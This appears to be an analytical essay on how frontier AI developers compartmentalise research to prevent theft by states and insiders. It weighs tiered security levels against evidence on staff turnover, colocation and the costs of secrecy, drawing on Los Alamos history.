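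Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. In its share-sale filing, it warns that competitors and people backed by foreign states could put pressure on employees after they join. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security. It also trains staff in counterintelligence, including how to recognise people who use romance to obtain secrets (known as honeypots), according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026).

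OpenAI's "tents" began as limits on conversation. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared areas. One person said "you either had everything or nothing". Another said the company had gradually got better at giving people only the information they needed. Like an ISL3 compartment, the tent had a codeword and a defined group of members.

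The reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and they describe physical barriers and rules without showing how well these work. A closed building keeps out curious colleagues and visitors, but it does little to protect research that staff inside can send through a widely accessible chat channel or store in a code repository that most of the company can open. OpenAI would still have to split its monorepo, and accept the drawbacks, to get the same separation in its code.

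### Effects on staffing and research

The best experiment on office attendance comes from Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. In *Nature* in 2024, Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang reported results for 1,612 graduate employees in engineering, marketing, accounting and finance. For six months, employees born on odd-numbered dates could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while those born on even-numbered dates came to the office every workday. Assigning people by birthday should have made the two groups similar in other respects.

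Resignations were a third lower among those who could work from home than among the office group, at 4.8 percent compared with 7.2 percent. The researchers found no difference in performance reviews or promotions over the following two years, and programmers in both groups wrote similar amounts of code. Managers had expected hybrid work to lower productivity slightly, but after the trial they thought it had slightly raised productivity.

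If the same rates applied to 1,000 AI researchers, ending hybrid work would lead to about 24 extra resignations in six months. Each person who left would take knowledge with them, possibly to a competitor, so a rule meant to prevent leaks could also cause some.

However, AI researchers may respond differently. Many earn far more than Trip.com's staff, and some would accept strict rules to work on the best models. The trial also compared three office days a week with five. It did not test the effect of making researchers leave their phones at the door or live beside their laboratory. Performance reviews may also not capture the value of an unusual idea.

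*Return to Office Mandates and Brain Drain* (2024), by Yuye Ding, Mark Ma and colleagues, found a similar pattern at 54 large American technology and finance companies. Employees' LinkedIn profiles showed that turnover rose by about 14 percent after the companies ordered people back to the office. Senior and skilled employees were especially likely to leave. This is weaker evidence than the trial because the companies chose when to introduce their rules, and some may have hoped that people would resign.

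Working in one place may also help research. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu examined 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents and found that teams spread across different places were less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams in one place. They could not assign teams at random, but their results suggest that a developer might improve its research by bringing its staff together. It could lose that benefit if it then stopped people on different floors from talking to each other.

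There is less evidence about secrecy between colleagues. The physicist Richard Feynman described a case from Los Alamos, the laboratory where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. A group of young soldiers did calculations without knowing what they were for, and completed three problems in nine months. After the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission to tell them about the bomb, they completed nine problems in three months, about nine times the earlier rate. Feynman said they had started inventing better methods and working at night. But he had also taken over the group, so better management may explain part of the improvement.

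Secrecy towards outsiders can also slow later work. The economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders mostly kept the inventions out of public view but also reduced the number of later inventions that built on them. Frontier AI developers already keep many methods from competitors, so the further slowdown from stricter compartments would occur mainly inside each company.

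No published study appears to measure how much compartments slow research at an AI developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on expert opinion for both the costs and the benefits. Anthropic is using a prototype of a highly secure research environment to measure lost productivity, which could provide a better estimate.

### The dispute over how far to go

People who favour the strictest measures think a top state would consider stealing frontier research worth an enormous effort. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a developer close to fully automating AI research. Anyone who stole a system capable of this research could use it to make further discoveries, so the damage would keep growing after the theft. Automation might also make strict security cheaper, because fewer people would need to enter the secure area.

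Their case is stronger because preparation takes a long time. A company that waits for proof of a serious theft may need years to finish a secure building. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who worked on both of RAND's studies, proposes a national programme to give American companies and their government the option of SL5 protection if it becomes strategically important. The programme includes staff and buildings as well as hardware and software. A developer could accept this argument and start preparing without ending remote work now.

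People who put speed first can reply that strict security is certain to slow research, while a theft may never happen. If new rules slowed research by 20 percent for a year, a developer six months ahead of its closest competitor would lose 2.4 months of that lead. Even if a theft would eliminate the whole lead and the rules would prevent every theft, the rules would preserve more of the lead on average only if the chance of a theft that year was above 40 percent. If the rules slowed research by only 5 percent, that threshold would fall to 10 percent.

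This calculation favours speed because it includes only the race between two companies. A government might care much more about a hostile state obtaining a dangerous capability than about a developer losing a few months. The calculation also treats every secret alike. Competitors may rediscover a small tuning trick within weeks, so Chen's company would gain little by making six people approve each mention of it, while a method that would stay secret for two years deserves more protection.

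Advocates of open exchange also worry about safety. Feynman recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know how the material they handled could start a nuclear chain reaction and had stored it in ways that could have caused a serious accident. The laboratory had to relax its secrecy to explain the danger. At an AI developer, someone who can't read another team's results may miss evidence that a model is unsafe. Compartments could also make it harder for whistleblowers to tell whether a problem is widespread. A company could reduce this risk by giving a small safety team access to every compartment, but that team would be an obvious target for spies.

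RAND's experts also disagreed about physical measures such as shielded rooms. Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals, which a skilled attacker nearby can sometimes use to reconstruct what a machine is processing. The cybersecurity specialists who doubted these measures had a reasonable point. Exposed passwords and badly configured systems are much easier to exploit, so shielding a building before fixing them would be a poor use of money. The intelligence specialists were thinking of states that would turn to harder methods once the easy ones stopped working. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* supports part of the intelligence specialists' case, finding that current standards rarely require enough protection against attacks using these signals outside classified sites.

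The two groups could agree on what to fix first and still disagree about construction, since adding shielding to a finished building is expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar pattern in the wider argument about productivity. Experts on both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would greatly reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's research was valuable enough to justify the disruption.

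For most research, ISL2 looks worthwhile on the available evidence because it reduces what an attacker can open with a stolen account and leaves working life mostly unchanged. The case for ISL3 is also fairly strong where a team's methods would give a competitor a real advantage. ISL4 and ISL5 are harder to justify for a whole company. They make more sense for a few projects whose secrets would stay valuable for years, especially those that already need few people from other teams.

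### Spies inside the secure site

Insiders who already work on site can still spy after remote work ends. The recorder found in OpenAI's conference room was a $14 circuit board, according to *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026). ISL4's ban on outside devices and its searches for hidden electronics are aimed at this kind of threat. Office work may give a spy more to overhear, since people discuss things at their desks that they might not put in a message.

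Los Alamos restricted its staff more than any AI developer is known to have done. Its scientists lived behind a fence, and the army read their mail and limited their travel. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there from 1944 to 1946, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He carried his notes out and handed them to a courier in nearby Santa Fe.

Oppenheimer had persuaded the army to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work across divisions, because he thought the bomb would take longer if they couldn't. This openness probably helped Fuchs, who learned about much more than his own calculations. David Greenglass, a machinist who also spied for the Soviet Union, knew far less and could provide only rough sketches of some parts.
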